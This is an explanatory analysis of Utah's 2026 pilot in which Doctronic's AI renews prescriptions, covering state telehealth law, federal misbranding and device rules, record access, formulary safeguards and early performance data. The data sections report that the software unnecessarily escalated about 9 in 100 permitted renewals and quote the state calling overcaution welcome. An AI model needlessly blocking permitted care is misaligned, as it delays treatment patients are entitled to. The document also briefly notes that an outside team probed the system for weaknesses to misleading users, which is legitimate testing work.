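Utah Code's *Scope of telehealth practice* (2023) applies to a "provider" who offers health services through electronic communication. A provider is an individual who holds one of several state licenses, so the statute would not ordinarily cover software. Section 16(A) of the agreement nevertheless requires Doctronic's software to meet the duties of a telehealth provider, with four sets of exceptions. In section 15(C), the Division agrees not to enforce the statute or its own telehealth rule, the Utah Administrative Code's *Telehealth*, as long as the software meets those duties.

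| Clause | What a telehealth provider must do | How the agreement treats the software |
|---|---|---|
| (2)(a) | Act within the scope of a license and meet the same standards as in traditional care | Must comply |
| (2)(b) | Establish a relationship with a new patient and show her the provider's credentials | Complies if it follows the workflow |
| (2)(c) | Before prescribing, obtain and document a history, establish a diagnosis and identify contraindications | Complies if it follows the workflow |
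| (2)(d) | Be available for follow-up care | Must comply |
| (2)(e) | Know the medical resources near the patient, including emergency care, in order to refer her | Complies if it follows the escalation protocols |
| (2)(f) | Create and keep medical records and make them available to the patient | Exempt |
| (2)(g) | Report the treatment to the patient's designated provider, unless she declines | Must comply |
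| (4) | Avoid prescribing solely on the basis of an online questionnaire, an email or the patient's own history | Complies if it follows the workflow |
| (5) | Have an active license and comply with the laws on licensed practice | Exempt |

Doctronic can meet the requirements on history and symptoms by following its own proposal. If the software asks its eight sets of questions and checks Surescripts, the Division will treat it as having taken an adequate history. But the software must also meet the ordinary standards of practice under clause (2)(a), so an interview that follows the workflow exactly could still fail to meet them if a careful clinician would have asked for a blood test.

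Doctronic relies on patients' answers, but the statute lets any telehealth provider take a history from the patient. Clause (4) only forbids relying solely on one of the three listed sources. Doctronic also uses a photograph of the label and the Surescripts record, so its software might have satisfied this clause without the exception, but the exception removes the doubt.

The exception on referrals changes more. A telehealth provider must know what care is available near the patient. The escalation protocols that replace this duty explain when a case goes to a Doctronic physician but don't cover local hospitals. If a patient in a remote part of Utah mentions during the interview that she has been fainting, the software can comply by sending her case to a physician who may be hundreds of miles away. Under section 16(B), any clinician who then deals with her directly by telehealth must be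 a licensed provider, and the statute requires that clinician to know where to send her, so her safety depends on how quickly the software hands her over.

Under the records exemption, Doctronic's software need not generate a medical record for the patient or make one available to her. She may want one when she sees a new doctor, or if a renewal harms her. Doctronic must log every decision point for review, but Schedule B doesn't give patients access to the log. The patient keeps any right she has under HIPAA to see her health information.

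Clause (2)(g) still requires the software to ask the patient whether she wants a report sent to her usual doctor, collect the doctor's contact details and send the report within two weeks unless she declines. Doctronic may therefore have to give the doctor an account of the renewal that it does not have to give the patient.

Nau objected, in comments to Drug Topics, that primary care physicians would not learn of a Doctronic renewal unless they went looking for it. If Doctronic complies with clause (2)(g), many of them will learn of it without looking. The duty doesn't help patients without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate that the Office of AI Policy cites. The written workflow also has no step for this duty and never mentions asking for the usual doctor's name.

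Doctronic may do this anyway. If it doesn't, it risks losing the Division's promise on telehealth, which depends on Doctronic meeting all the obligations in section 16(A). Section 6(J) sets out a process for correcting breaches, but it covers only the obligations in section 6, so Doctronic could not count on a chance to fix the problem first.

Clause (2)(a) also requires a provider to act within the scope of her license, and the software has no license. The agreement exempts the software from clause (5), which requires an active license, but not from clause (2)(a). Read literally, clause (2)(a) would have put Doctronic in breach from the first day. Because that reading would make the Division's promise worthless, a court would probably avoid it and treat the limits in Schedule B as the software's scope.

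If a patient develops a cough on lisinopril and needs a different drug, only a clinician can provide that care. The Utah Office of AI Policy says that Doctronic's doctors will follow up with individual patients as needed, but Schedule B doesn't specify whether a follow-up visit is free or costs the company's usual $39.

### A mail-order pharmacy in another state

Doctronic's website accepts only in-state pharmacies, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). For example, a woman in Logan, Utah, who normally gets her lisinopril from a mail-order pharmacy in Arizona because her insurer charges her less there couldn't choose that pharmacy on the site.

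The contract, worded a little differently, lets Doctronic send renewals to a pharmacist "licensed in the state" and doesn't expressly say where he must work (Section 15(A)). Utah has a class of pharmacy, Class D, for out-of-state pharmacies that sell to people in Utah, but a pharmacy's license is separate from a pharmacist's. If the pharmacist in Arizona has no Utah license, Section 15(A) doesn't permit Doctronic to send him renewals.

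The woman might have the renewal sent to a pharmacy in Logan and then ask the Arizona pharmacy to take it over. Utah's pharmacy rules allow the transfer of prescriptions that still have refills. If the Doctronic renewal has no refills, there will be nothing left to transfer once she collects the pills.

If a renewal reaches an Arizona pharmacy, the pharmacist has to decide whether it is valid under Arizona law. In Phase One, the pharmacist can treat it much like any other prescription from an out-of-state physician, because a Utah-licensed physician has approved it. In the later phases, the pharmacist would receive an order in a physician's name with a notice that it came from an AI, and would need to know whether Arizona accepts it as the physician's own order.

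Utah's waiver doesn't settle whether an Arizona pharmacist may fill a renewal from Doctronic. The Division promised only not to use its own enforcement powers, which don't extend to Arizona pharmacist licenses. Under section 6(D) of the agreement, Doctronic is responsible for obtaining any permission it needs from other governments. Arizona's pharmacy board could therefore take action against a pharmacist for filling a renewal that Utah had allowed Doctronic to send.

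Utah's permission could still have some indirect effect in other states. Utah's definition of a practitioner refers to authority from "the appropriate jurisdiction", and another state might define the term similarly. A pharmacist there would then look to Utah law to decide whether the named physician could prescribe. Even if she could, the pharmacist would still have to decide whether an order that software issued in her name was hers.

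The Arizona pharmacy would also have to consider Utah law when mailing the pills to Logan. The Utah Code describes an out-of-state mail service pharmacy as one that ships drugs to Utah patients under a "lawfully issued prescription". The pharmacy would therefore want the renewal to be valid in both states, and the Division has made no promise to the pharmacy.

The woman has easier options. A Utah pharmacy may mail her the drug, or the Arizona pharmacy can ask her regular physician for an ordinary prescription. But if she runs out while visiting Arizona, she may have trouble getting even an emergency refill. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites a legal review that found that only Arizona and Oklahoma restrict such refills to declared states of emergency.

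## Whether federal drug and device law allows it

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal statutes. Its agreement with Doctronic makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permits it needs, and the Utah Office of AI Policy can ask to see them. The President's executive order on state AI laws doesn't help Doctronic, because an executive order can't waive a statute either.

Doctronic could also lose its protection under state law if it lacks a required federal permit. Section 6 of the agreement requires the company to obtain the necessary permits, and an uncorrected breach of that section voids the agreement. The office seems unlikely to raise such a breach on its own, since it knew what the software was for when it signed. The breach would be much harder to ignore if a court or the FDA decided that the software needed federal authorization.

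Two parts of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act matter for the pilot. One limits who may prescribe drugs, and the other regulates medical devices. Doctronic could comply with one and still violate the other.

### Who has to write the prescription

Under the act, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". Dispensing it any other way is misbranding, even if the bottle contains the right pills and the label is accurate. The rule doesn't affect the loratadine and melatonin on Doctronic's formulary, which people can buy without a prescription.

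Because the offense is dispensing the drug, the pharmacist who fills an invalid renewal is the most direct offender. The act also prohibits causing a violation, so the government could pursue Doctronic for sending the renewal.

Sara Gerke, the Illinois law professor who questioned Utah's acne pilot, made the misbranding argument in the New England Journal of Medicine with Ravi Parikh of Emory University and I. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School (*Utah's Prescription-Renewal Pilot Program*, 2026). They argue that federal law requires a prescription from a licensed practitioner, and that there may be no such prescription if software decides alone, according to an excerpt in gutsandgrowth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*. They say Utah's permission wouldn't solve this because federal law would override state law. They accept that AI renewals may help patients in carefully defined settings,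 according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*.

The article calls it "unclear" whether Doctronic's system complies. Gerke went further in *Paper*, a University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign news release about the article, saying the plain text calls for "a licensed human physician, not an AI tool". "Physician" is slightly too narrow, because nurse practitioners and physician assistants also write valid prescriptions, but her main point, that the practitioner has to be human, doesn't depend on that word.

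Doctronic can't solve the problem by relying on the doctor who first prescribed the drug. The act lets a pharmacy refill a prescription if the prescriber has authorized the refill, but a renewal needs a new prescription.

One reply is that states decide who may prescribe. The federal phrase "licensed by law" depends on state law, since states license health professionals. When Utah let nurse practitioners prescribe, pharmacists could fill their prescriptions without Congress adding nurse practitioners to the federal act. By the same logic, a state could make software a lawful prescriber, and federal law would not override that decision because the two would not conflict.

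Robert Steinbrook, a physician at Public Citizen who opposes the pilot, comes close to accepting this. In *Outrage of the Month*, Steinbrook (2026) writes that drugs dispensed without a licensed practitioner's prescription would have been misbranded "without this waiver", which implies that the waiver prevents the offense. He adds that it remains unclear whether a "practitioner" can be nonhuman, and that Congress or the courts may have to decide.

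Steinbrook gives the waiver too much credit, because it promises not to punish unlicensed practice but doesn't grant a license. A state would have a better argument if it enacted a licensing law for medical AI, as the Cicero Institute proposes, but it would still have to persuade a court that software can be a practitioner.

Utah also replies that each renewal has a human prescriber, because a licensed physician's name is on it. The dispute is then whether a prescription can be hers if she never saw it. The federal act doesn't specify how much a practitioner must do for a prescription to count as hers. But if her name alone were enough, a company could pay a physician to use her name and dispense any drug it liked, and requiring a human prescriber wouldn't protect patients.

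The office's theory that a physician can approve renewals in advance through a protocol is stronger, because the physician has made at least some medical decisions. It is strongest if the named prescriber wrote the protocol or studied it before adopting it, but the agreement doesn't require her to have done either.

### Why the phase matters

The misbranding argument is weak in Phase One because, as the Utah Office of AI Policy points out, a licensed practitioner must authorize every request. That remains true when the practitioner uses software to prepare the decision.

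Gerke said in the news release that "what's happening in Utah" might violate the law. As a claim about misbranding, that was premature if physicians were still approving every renewal. The University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal* describes the article's subject as a system that "will begin" deciding without direct oversight after 250 cases. The misbranding problem arises with those later renewals.

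In Phase Two, the physician reviews a renewal only "soon after the prescription is issued", as the Utah Department of Commerce told the Medical Licensing Board. A patient might collect her pills on Monday and the physician might not open the file until Tuesday. The physician's approval would be good evidence that the renewal was medically sound, but it is hard to see how it could make the order the physician's own after the pharmacist had dispensed the drug.

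In Phase Three, physicians will never look at 90–95% of renewals. The department calls this semi-autonomous because physicians will keep checking random samples. Sampling can show whether the software is working well, but no practitioner decides on the renewals outside the sample. For those, Utah would have to rely entirely on the protocol or the physician's name.

### Whether the software is a medical device

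The act defines devices broadly, to include instruments, machines and similar articles "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The definition excludes products that work mainly through chemical action in the body, which the act generally treats as drugs. The FDA has long applied the definition to software.

Whether software is a medical device under federal law depends on its intended use. Doctronic's own proposal to have software take over the physician's part in renewals is the best evidence that its product is a device. Deciding whether a patient with high blood pressure should keep taking lisinopril is a treatment decision, so the software fits the definition unless an exemption applies.

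Congress created the relevant exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. It covers decision-support software, which helps a clinician reach a decision, only if the software meets four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated January 29, gives the agency's current interpretation of those conditions.

| Condition | Phase One | Phase Three |
|---|---|---|
| The software doesn't analyze medical images or signals from tests or monitors | Probably met | Probably met |
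| It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines | Met | Met |
| It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional | Arguable | Not met |
| It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it | Depends on what the physician can see | Not met |

Under the first condition, the FDA counts an image as medical if software analyzes it for a medical purpose, even if nobody took it for that purpose. That could arguably cover Doctronic's photographs of pill bottles, although the software only reads the text on the label and the FDA's examples are pictures of the body or of tissue. Nolla Health's acne software chooses treatments partly from images of the patient's face, so it would probably fail the condition even while a physician approves every prescription.

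Doctronic's software clearly fails the third condition once it decides renewals alone. The FDA defines a health care professional as someone licensed, registered or certified to provide care, and in Phase Three no such person receives a recommendation about whether to renew. Doctronic could argue that every renewal goes to a pharmacist, whom the FDA counts as a professional. But the pharmacist receives an order to fill, and the FDA does not exempt software that issues a specific treatment directive or is intended to replace a professional's judgment. The agency also writes that software making recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

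The fourth condition is about how much the professional can check. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the data it relied on. It also wants the software to flag missing information about the patient. In Phase Three, there is usually no professional to read this information.

In Phase One, the result depends on what the physician sees. If she sees only a recommendation to renew lisinopril for 90 days, she has little to review. If she also sees the patient's answers, the guideline and a warning that there is no recent potassium test, she can reach her own view. The agreement doesn't specify what the reviewing physician must see. The FDA also considers how automated the software is, because people tend to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, a concern Public Citizen shares.

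On January 6, the day Utah announced the pilot, the FDA loosened its policy by issuing revised guidance, which it replaced with the current version three weeks later. The main change, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, concerns software that gives a clinician one specific answer instead of a list of options. Under the 2022 guidance, such software was a device. It still fails the third condition, but the FDA now chooses not to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

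This change could help Doctronic in Phase One, where a physician may receive a single recommendation to renew. It does little for the later phases, because the FDA's examples describe software that gives a professional something to consider or finalize. Gonzalez and Newberger also point out that the agency can withdraw a policy of non-enforcement at any time.

The guidance isn't binding, so a court could read the exemption differently. But the statute itself refers to a "health care professional," and a court would struggle to apply that phrase to software that makes decisions without one.

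Even if the software is a device, the FDA might not require a review before it goes on the market. Under separate policies, the agency doesn't enforce that requirement for some lower-risk software, including some that patients use. Gerke therefore says that a device would "typically" need premarket review. Doctronic would have to show that software that renews prescriptions for blood thinners and heart drugs is low-risk enough to qualify.

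Doctronic's free chatbot raises a separate question under federal device law because it tells members of the public about their conditions. Utah's agreement does not cover the chatbot, since section 15(E) excludes all of the company's other services.

### Doctronic's defense

Doctronic claimed that its renewals were "the practice of medicine" and therefore exempt from FDA authority, Aguilar (2026) reported in *AI doctors are coming. Should FDA make sure they're safe?*. Aguilar, a reporter for the health news site STAT, spoke to more than a dozen executives, legal scholars and policy experts and concluded that the exemption was much less clear-cut than the company suggested. He wrote that Doctronic might be planning to market a medical device without authorization.

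The company's argument has a sensible basis. States, not the FDA, license the people who make medical decisions, so software that takes over a physician's decisions arguably belongs under the same state system. Bressman, who wants to license AI on similar grounds, still concludes that Doctronic's use of AI meets the definition of a device under the FDA's guidance.

Daniel Aaron, the University of Utah law professor who criticized the pilot's data, reaches the same conclusion. He told the physician and columnist Leana Wen that companies must show that a medical device is safe and effective before they deploy it broadly, according to Deseret News. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) quotes Doctronic's promise of an assessment that "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow". Doctronic can cite that promise as proof that the software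 practices medicine, but the promise also shows that the company intends the software for treating patients, which is the test for a device.

The weakness in Doctronic's defense is that calling a renewal medical practice doesn't settle how the law treats the software that produces it. Something can be part of medical practice and a device at the same time. A surgeon who operates with a laser is practicing medicine under a Utah license, but the FDA still regulates the laser.

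Doctronic's answers to the two federal questions also conflict. To avoid misbranding, it needs the named physician to be the prescriber. But then the software is her tool, and a tool for deciding on treatment is a device unless it meets the exemption. If Doctronic says instead that the software itself is the practitioner, it has to explain how an unlicensed program can be "licensed by law". The company can avoid this conflict most easily in Phase One, where a physician makes the decision and the software may qualify as decision support, but that phase also saves the least physician time.

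### What the FDA has said and done

The FDA has said very little. It told reporters in January that the pilot was outside its purview, and according to Wen, it later indicated that autonomous prescribing systems fall outside its regulatory scope. Bressman wrote in April that the agency had not commented publicly on the pilot, which is hard to reconcile with those reports unless he was discounting brief remarks to the press. He also reported that Doctronic said it had not been in touch with the FDA, though he thought that might soon change.

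In July an FDA spokesperson said in a statement to the Associated Press that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots but was committed to encouraging innovation "while keeping safety at the center of every decision". The AP article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, describes the agency's approach as hands-off, at least under the current administration.

The FDA had already cleared a product that talks to patients, so the claim about chatbots needs some explanation. On December 23, 2025, the agency issued a clearance letter to UpDoc for software that helps people with type 2 diabetes manage their medication, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. Patients enter data by voice or chat and receive new instructions under a treatment plan that a health care provider specified. UpDoc announced the clearance in June 2026 and described the product as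 the first cleared device to use patient-facing large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The FDA may not count it as a chatbot because the conversation is only one part of it.

UpDoc's clearance weakens any argument that the device system has no route for software like Doctronic's. UpDoc used the 510(k) process, which generally requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. But UpDoc's software covers one disease and carries out a provider's plan, whereas Doctronic's covers about 190 drugs and decides whether treatment should continue. The clearance shows that a company can ask the FDA to review this kind of software, but it doesn't mean that the FDA would accept Doctronic's product.

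The FDA's public remarks don't amount to a ruling that the pilot is lawful. The agency could formally determine that the software isn't a device, or call it a device and announce that it won't enforce the rules. Its remarks in January and to Wen are closer to the first position, but a comment to a reporter doesn't bind the agency. Even a formal interpretation wouldn't settle the question, since federal courts now decide for themselves what a statute means.

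The difference matters most if the FDA later decides to act. A new commissioner could send Doctronic a warning letter without reversing any decision. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a later administration could also bring them over renewals from 2026. Doctronic would have a sympathetic defense because it operated openly while the FDA showed no interest, but Utah's waiver wouldn't protect it.

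The law has little practical effect unless the FDA enforces it. Patients can't enforce the federal act themselves, although a violation might still matter in a malpractice suit. Gerke, Parikh and Cohen write, in a passage Steinbrook quotes, that "nothing will happen" if the agency doesn't act against Doctronic. They fear that the FDA will "look the other way" and leave patients and clinicians without assurances of safety.

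The questions were still open in October, when Gerke raised them again about Nolla's first prescriptions. Nolla had announced "regulatory authorization" for its product, according to ASCO AI in Oncology, but Utah's approval doesn't replace the FDA's. As of early December, there was no sign that the FDA had cleared Doctronic's software or acted against the company.

### The Healthy Technology Act

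A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would resolve the misbranding question by adding AI and machine learning technology to the meaning of "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". The technology would qualify only if a state statute authorized it to prescribe the drug in question and the FDA approved, cleared or authorized it, through the ordinary routes for devices or under its emergency powers. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) explains that AI that met both conditions could prescribe without human sign-off.

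The bill alone wouldn't make Doctronic's later phases lawful, because the company has no known FDA authorization. It is less clear whether Utah meets the bill's other condition, authorization "pursuant to a statute". The Office of AI Policy made its agreement under a statute, but an opponent could reply that legislators never voted to let software prescribe lisinopril, and that the office only agreed to a temporary test. For agreements made under Utah's 2026 amendment, the office would have the stronger argument.

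Critics also cite the bill as evidence that AI doesn't count as a practitioner under current law, since Congress would otherwise have no need to add it. Bressman concludes only that the law is "at minimum, unsettled" until such a bill passes. Doctronic could reply that the bill's purpose, according to its official title in the U.S. Congress record, is to "clarify" that AI can qualify, which suggests that its sponsor thought the current wording was at least open to that reading. Neither inference is strong, because a bill that hasn't passed shows only what its supporters wanted.

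The second condition is harder to reconcile with Doctronic's claim that its software is outside the FDA's authority, because even a bill meant to let AI prescribe would require FDA authorization as well as a state's permission.

H.R. 238 was introduced on January 7, 2025, and is still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*. AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, lists an earlier version as defunct. Unless H.R. 238 passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse too, and a member would have to introduce it again.

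## What a careful renewal requires, and how the AI has done

Federal law bears on whether software may renew prescriptions, but a malpractice claim depends on whether one patient's renewal met the standard of care. Courts usually learn what that standard required from expert witnesses, who describe what careful clinicians do.

In its June letter, the American College of Physicians wrote that a renewal may require a review of recent symptoms, laboratory monitoring, other illnesses, interactions and side effects. It may also depend on whether the patient takes the drug as directed and whether her condition or goals have changed. Renewing an allergy pill, for example, doesn't involve all of these checks.

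Doctronic's interview covers most of that list, but many of the answers come from the patient. Under the workflow in its agreement with the Utah Office of AI Policy, the software asks patients whether they have completed the laboratory tests that people on their drug should have. A woman taking lisinopril can truthfully say yes without knowing that the test showed her kidneys were beginning to fail. A clinician who can't find a recent result can often renew for 30 days and order the test. The workflow has no step for the software to order a test, so the software would have to escalate the case.

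### What a pharmacy history leaves out

In its May 6 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's electronic health record, which the office called "a clinical narrative". The software already queries Surescripts, but that mainly shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed, and the office called it "a fill record".

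A full record may contain several years of laboratory results, so a clinician can see whether kidney function is declining. It may also contain blood pressure and heart rate readings, which can show that a drug has become too strong for the patient. It may include things the patient might not mention, such as a recent pregnancy, a bad reaction to a single dose, or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone who takes an antidepressant. Hospital notes may show that a specialist told her last week to stop a drug, even if the pharmacy data still show an active prescription.

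The office then argued that ordinary prescribers often lack this information or don't use it. Emergency physicians may rely on Surescripts or on what the patient tells them. Telehealth companies renew drugs for people they have never treated, and pharmacists can give emergency refills from dispensing records. In primary care, a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests.

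This is a serious argument, because the law requires reasonable care, not perfect care. But the office acknowledged that little national data exists on how closely clinicians review each renewal, so nobody knows how common quick approvals are. It also described the queue as a recognized contributor to medication errors, so the queue is a poor model of careful practice. A covering clinician who notices something odd can also usually open the patient's chart, even if she seldom does.

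The office conceded much of this. An emergency physician usually treats a short-term problem and can examine the patient, but Doctronic's pilot is mostly about chronic disease. In chronic disease, a dose may no longer be right if the patient's kidneys, blood pressure or mood have changed since the last visit. The office wrote that neither one Surescripts query nor one conversation with an AI reliably captures those changes.

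### Three options for health records

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three ways to respond. Option A would have allowed a renewal only if Doctronic retrieved the patient's record from another provider, or if she agreed to a free telehealth visit with a Doctronic clinician on her first or second use of the service. Under Option B, Doctronic would have to recommend one of those steps, but the patient could decline both and still get her renewal, and the company would record her reason for declining. Option C was to change nothing.

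The office chose Option B. It worried that Option A would exclude people without a regular doctor, who may benefit most from the pilot, and it wanted data on why patients refuse to share their records. It also thought Option A would add little safety, because physicians review every renewal in Phase One and the formulary already excludes the drugs for which records matter most.

The argument from physician review no longer applies after Phase One. In Phase Three, a patient could decline both steps and receive a renewal that no clinician had reviewed, from software that had no laboratory results. Option A also leaves a gap, because a video visit creates a new record but doesn't recover old test results, although the clinician could order new tests.

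The State of Utah's slides for the Medical Licensing Board later listed improved record requirements among its changes to the pilot, which suggests that the office acted on at least part of its recommendation. But in August, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions wrote in JAMA Internal Medicine that public materials don't show that the software can access laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see", they wrote, as quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

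### Whether the formulary excludes drugs that need blood tests

The case for Option B depends heavily on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's claim that the formulary excludes "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring". The published formulary, attached to the agreement, contradicts this.

The formulary includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose physicians set by blood tests. It also includes spironolactone and furosemide, two diuretics that can push potassium too high or too low, and lisinopril, which can raise potassium. The memorandum itself lists kidney tests for metformin, a diabetes drug, and liver tests for statins as useful laboratory results, and metformin and five statins are on the formulary. The office later required blood tests for some of the drugs it kept.

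The office's claim is roughly right if "routine" means every few weeks. The formulary excludes warfarin, lithium, digoxin and methotrexate, which need frequent tests because a small error in the dose can be dangerous. But many of the remaining drugs call for a test once or twice a year, and a patient whose prescription has run out may well be overdue for one. So although the office kept out some of the riskiest drugs, it can't conclude from this that health records would add little for the others.

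### Safeguards for particular drugs

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also proposed stricter rules for several drugs after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns. The last column lists related formulary drugs that the office did not name.

| Drugs | What the office proposed | Related drugs not named |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide (irregular heart rhythm) | Remove it, along with similar drugs | None listed for arrhythmia |
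| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel (blood thinners) | Safety questions before every refill; a first supply of 30 days; current laboratory results on file; a physician visit at about day 90, then a review twice a year | Ticagrelor |
| Prednisone, methylprednisolone (steroids) | No automatic renewal of short, tapering courses; for long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter | Dexamethasone and prednisolone, for the long-term visits |
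| Chlorthalidone (diuretic) | A basic metabolic panel, which measures kidney function and salts in the blood, within 30 days of the first refill; a physician visit at day 90 | Furosemide, torsemide, hydrochlorothiazide, spironolactone |

The questions about blood thinners are the most detailed. The software must ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, black stools, signs of bleeding in the brain, new use of painkillers such as ibuprofen, and recent or planned procedures. A yes to any of these questions sends the case to a physician. The question about black stools would catch some of the bleeding ulcers that worry Alan Smith, the chair of the Medical Licensing Board, but it would miss an ulcer that hasn't bled yet.

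The office requires current laboratory results before a blood thinner is released, which is something close to Option A for those three drugs. That is sensible, but it is hard to see why ticagrelor is exempt from the safety questions, or why chlorthalidone needs a blood test when furosemide doesn't. Most likely, the office was responding to the board members' specific complaints rather than reviewing the formulary drug by drug. None of these rules adds protection for the woman with failing kidneys who takes lisinopril.

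The state has since confirmed that flecainide is off the list. On the other drugs, the State of Utah's slides mention only a "clarification of process on certain drugs", so an outsider can't tell which of the proposed checks Doctronic now performs.

### The study of 500 urgent-care cases

Doctronic's evidence before the launch was a study by its own scientists, which it attached to the proposal in its agreement with the Utah Office of AI Policy. The scientists compared its AI with board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. They found no clinical hallucinations (invented medical information). When the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the AI's in 36.1% of cases.

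The AI and the clinician disagreed on the diagnosis in about 95 cases but on the treatment in only 4, so in at least 91 cases they chose the same treatment despite different diagnoses. That can be reasonable, since many minor infections call for the same rest and fluids. But it also shows that matching treatment plans is an easy test to pass, at least in urgent care.

It is also the wrong test for renewals. An urgent-care patient wants a new complaint diagnosed, while someone renewing a blood pressure drug may feel well and be in danger from a change she can't feel, such as rising potassium. The study's headline results don't measure whether the AI can read a pill bottle, spot an overdue blood test or recognize that a drug is no longer needed.

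The 99% figure became part of the public case for the pilot anyway. Deseret News (2026) reported it on the day of the announcement and correctly described it as a match with physicians' treatment plans. By April the description had changed slightly. According to Axios, the Department of Commerce had said that the AI's "prescription recommendations" matched those of human doctors in more than 99% of cases. In a story about renewals, most readers would take that for a result about prescribing.

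### The first five months of renewals

The state published the first real renewal data in May, covering the first five months of Phase One. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% for reasons such as complications or a need for new lab work, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. If the first physician was not satisfied with a recommended renewal, a second reviewed it.

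Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, and neither outlet gives its size. The percentages are easier to follow as counts for 100 requests.

| What happened | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | About 66 |
| Software recommended renewal, the first physician wanted more information, and the second found renewal appropriate | About 4 |
| Software recommended renewal, and neither physician found it appropriate on the information gathered | About 2 |
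| Software escalated, and the physician agreed | About 19 |
| Software escalated, and the physician found this overly cautious | About 9 |

The first physician therefore agreed with the software in about 85 of 100 requests. In most of the disagreements, the software was too cautious, which takes more of the patient's time but is much less likely to hurt her than a bad renewal.

Doctronic prefers to cite 97%, the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate. The first physician alone agreed with 91%. The higher figure is biased upward because the second physician saw only the cases the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the score but never lower it. If second physicians had also checked the 66 renewals the first physicians approved, and questioned them at the same rate as the first physicians did, they would have questioned another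 6.

The choice between the two numbers could determine when physicians stop checking renewals in advance. Doctronic meets the office's general threshold of 95% agreement if the figure is 97%, but not if it is 91%. Because Doctronic's contract sets no number, the office would have to choose the threshold and how to measure agreement. It should use the first physician's answer, or have two physicians judge every case independently.

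The first physician questioned 9% of the recommended renewals because she wanted more information, such as confirmatory laboratory results. The office described the same gap in its memorandum. But the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could object only to gaps they noticed. If a patient forgot to mention a hospital stay, the AI and the physician could both wrongly support renewing the prescription.

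The disagreements don't look alarming. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy reported that Doctronic had rated the risk in these cases with a published scoring method, and that none scored above "minor-to-moderate". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team found potential weaknesses when people try to mislead the system, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

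Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, but the state office wrote that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget. Approving more requests would help some of the 9 in 100 patients whom the software escalated unnecessarily, but it could also add to the 2 in 100 whose renewals neither physician accepted. It would also make the existing data less useful, since the data came from a more cautious version.

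### Results through September

According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of later figures, patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. The figures come from reports that Doctronic filed with the state. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained them, and KUER published them on October 22.

That is under 26% of requests, far below the 72% in the May data. The two figures probably count different things. Many requests may have ended before the medical questions because the drug wasn't on the list, the photograph was unreadable or the patient gave up. Still, the AI didn't complete a renewal for about three-quarters of the people who asked, which weakens the argument that the pilot has already made care easier to get.

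The total also helps explain why the pilot has stayed in Phase One for so long. Each of the nine drug classes needs 250 filled prescriptions, so at most two can have reached that number if there have been fewer than 600 renewals in all.

Doctors flagged safety concerns in 13 of the renewals they reviewed, and in each case both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. That is a little over 2% if they reviewed nearly all of the completed renewals, and a higher share if they reviewed fewer. The lower figure is close to the 3% of recommended renewals that satisfied neither physician in the first five months.

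Doctronic says there have been no adverse events, which is good news but weak evidence of safety. When an event hasn't occurred in a given number of trials, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at three divided by that number. For 600 renewals, this is 1 in 200, which would mean 100 adverse events a year at 20,000 renewals a year. The true rate may be far lower, but 600 renewals are too few to establish that. The calculation also assumes that Doctronic would have learned of every event, and it covers renewals that a physician had approved, so the software might do worse alone.

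Everything up to this point comes from the company or from physicians who work with it. The state has begun an independent review, which Nonalgorithmic describes as the work of 10 volunteer clinicians, not an official auditor. In October, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that the state was also bringing in outside evaluators as it expanded the program. By early December, there was no sign of published results from the review or of a peer-reviewed study of the software's renewals. Medical journals have published commentaries on the pilot's design, including Michelle Mello's and the August article in JAMA Internal Medicine.

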